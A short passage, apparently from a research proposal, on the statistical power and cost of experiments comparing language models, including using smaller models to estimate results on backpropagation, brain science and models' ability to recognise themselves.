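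With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, a gap between two models would need to be about 4 percentage points to stand out from chance variation in the questions. Differences between training runs add further variation, so each model should be trained at least twice. Fourteen runs with billions of weights would be expensive. Marosi and Antal used models with 60 million to 1 billion weights to predict delays in models with 7 billion, so smaller models could probably give a first answer on backpropagation and brain science. They would be much less useful for self-location, because a small model might fail to recognise itself however much text it was trained on.
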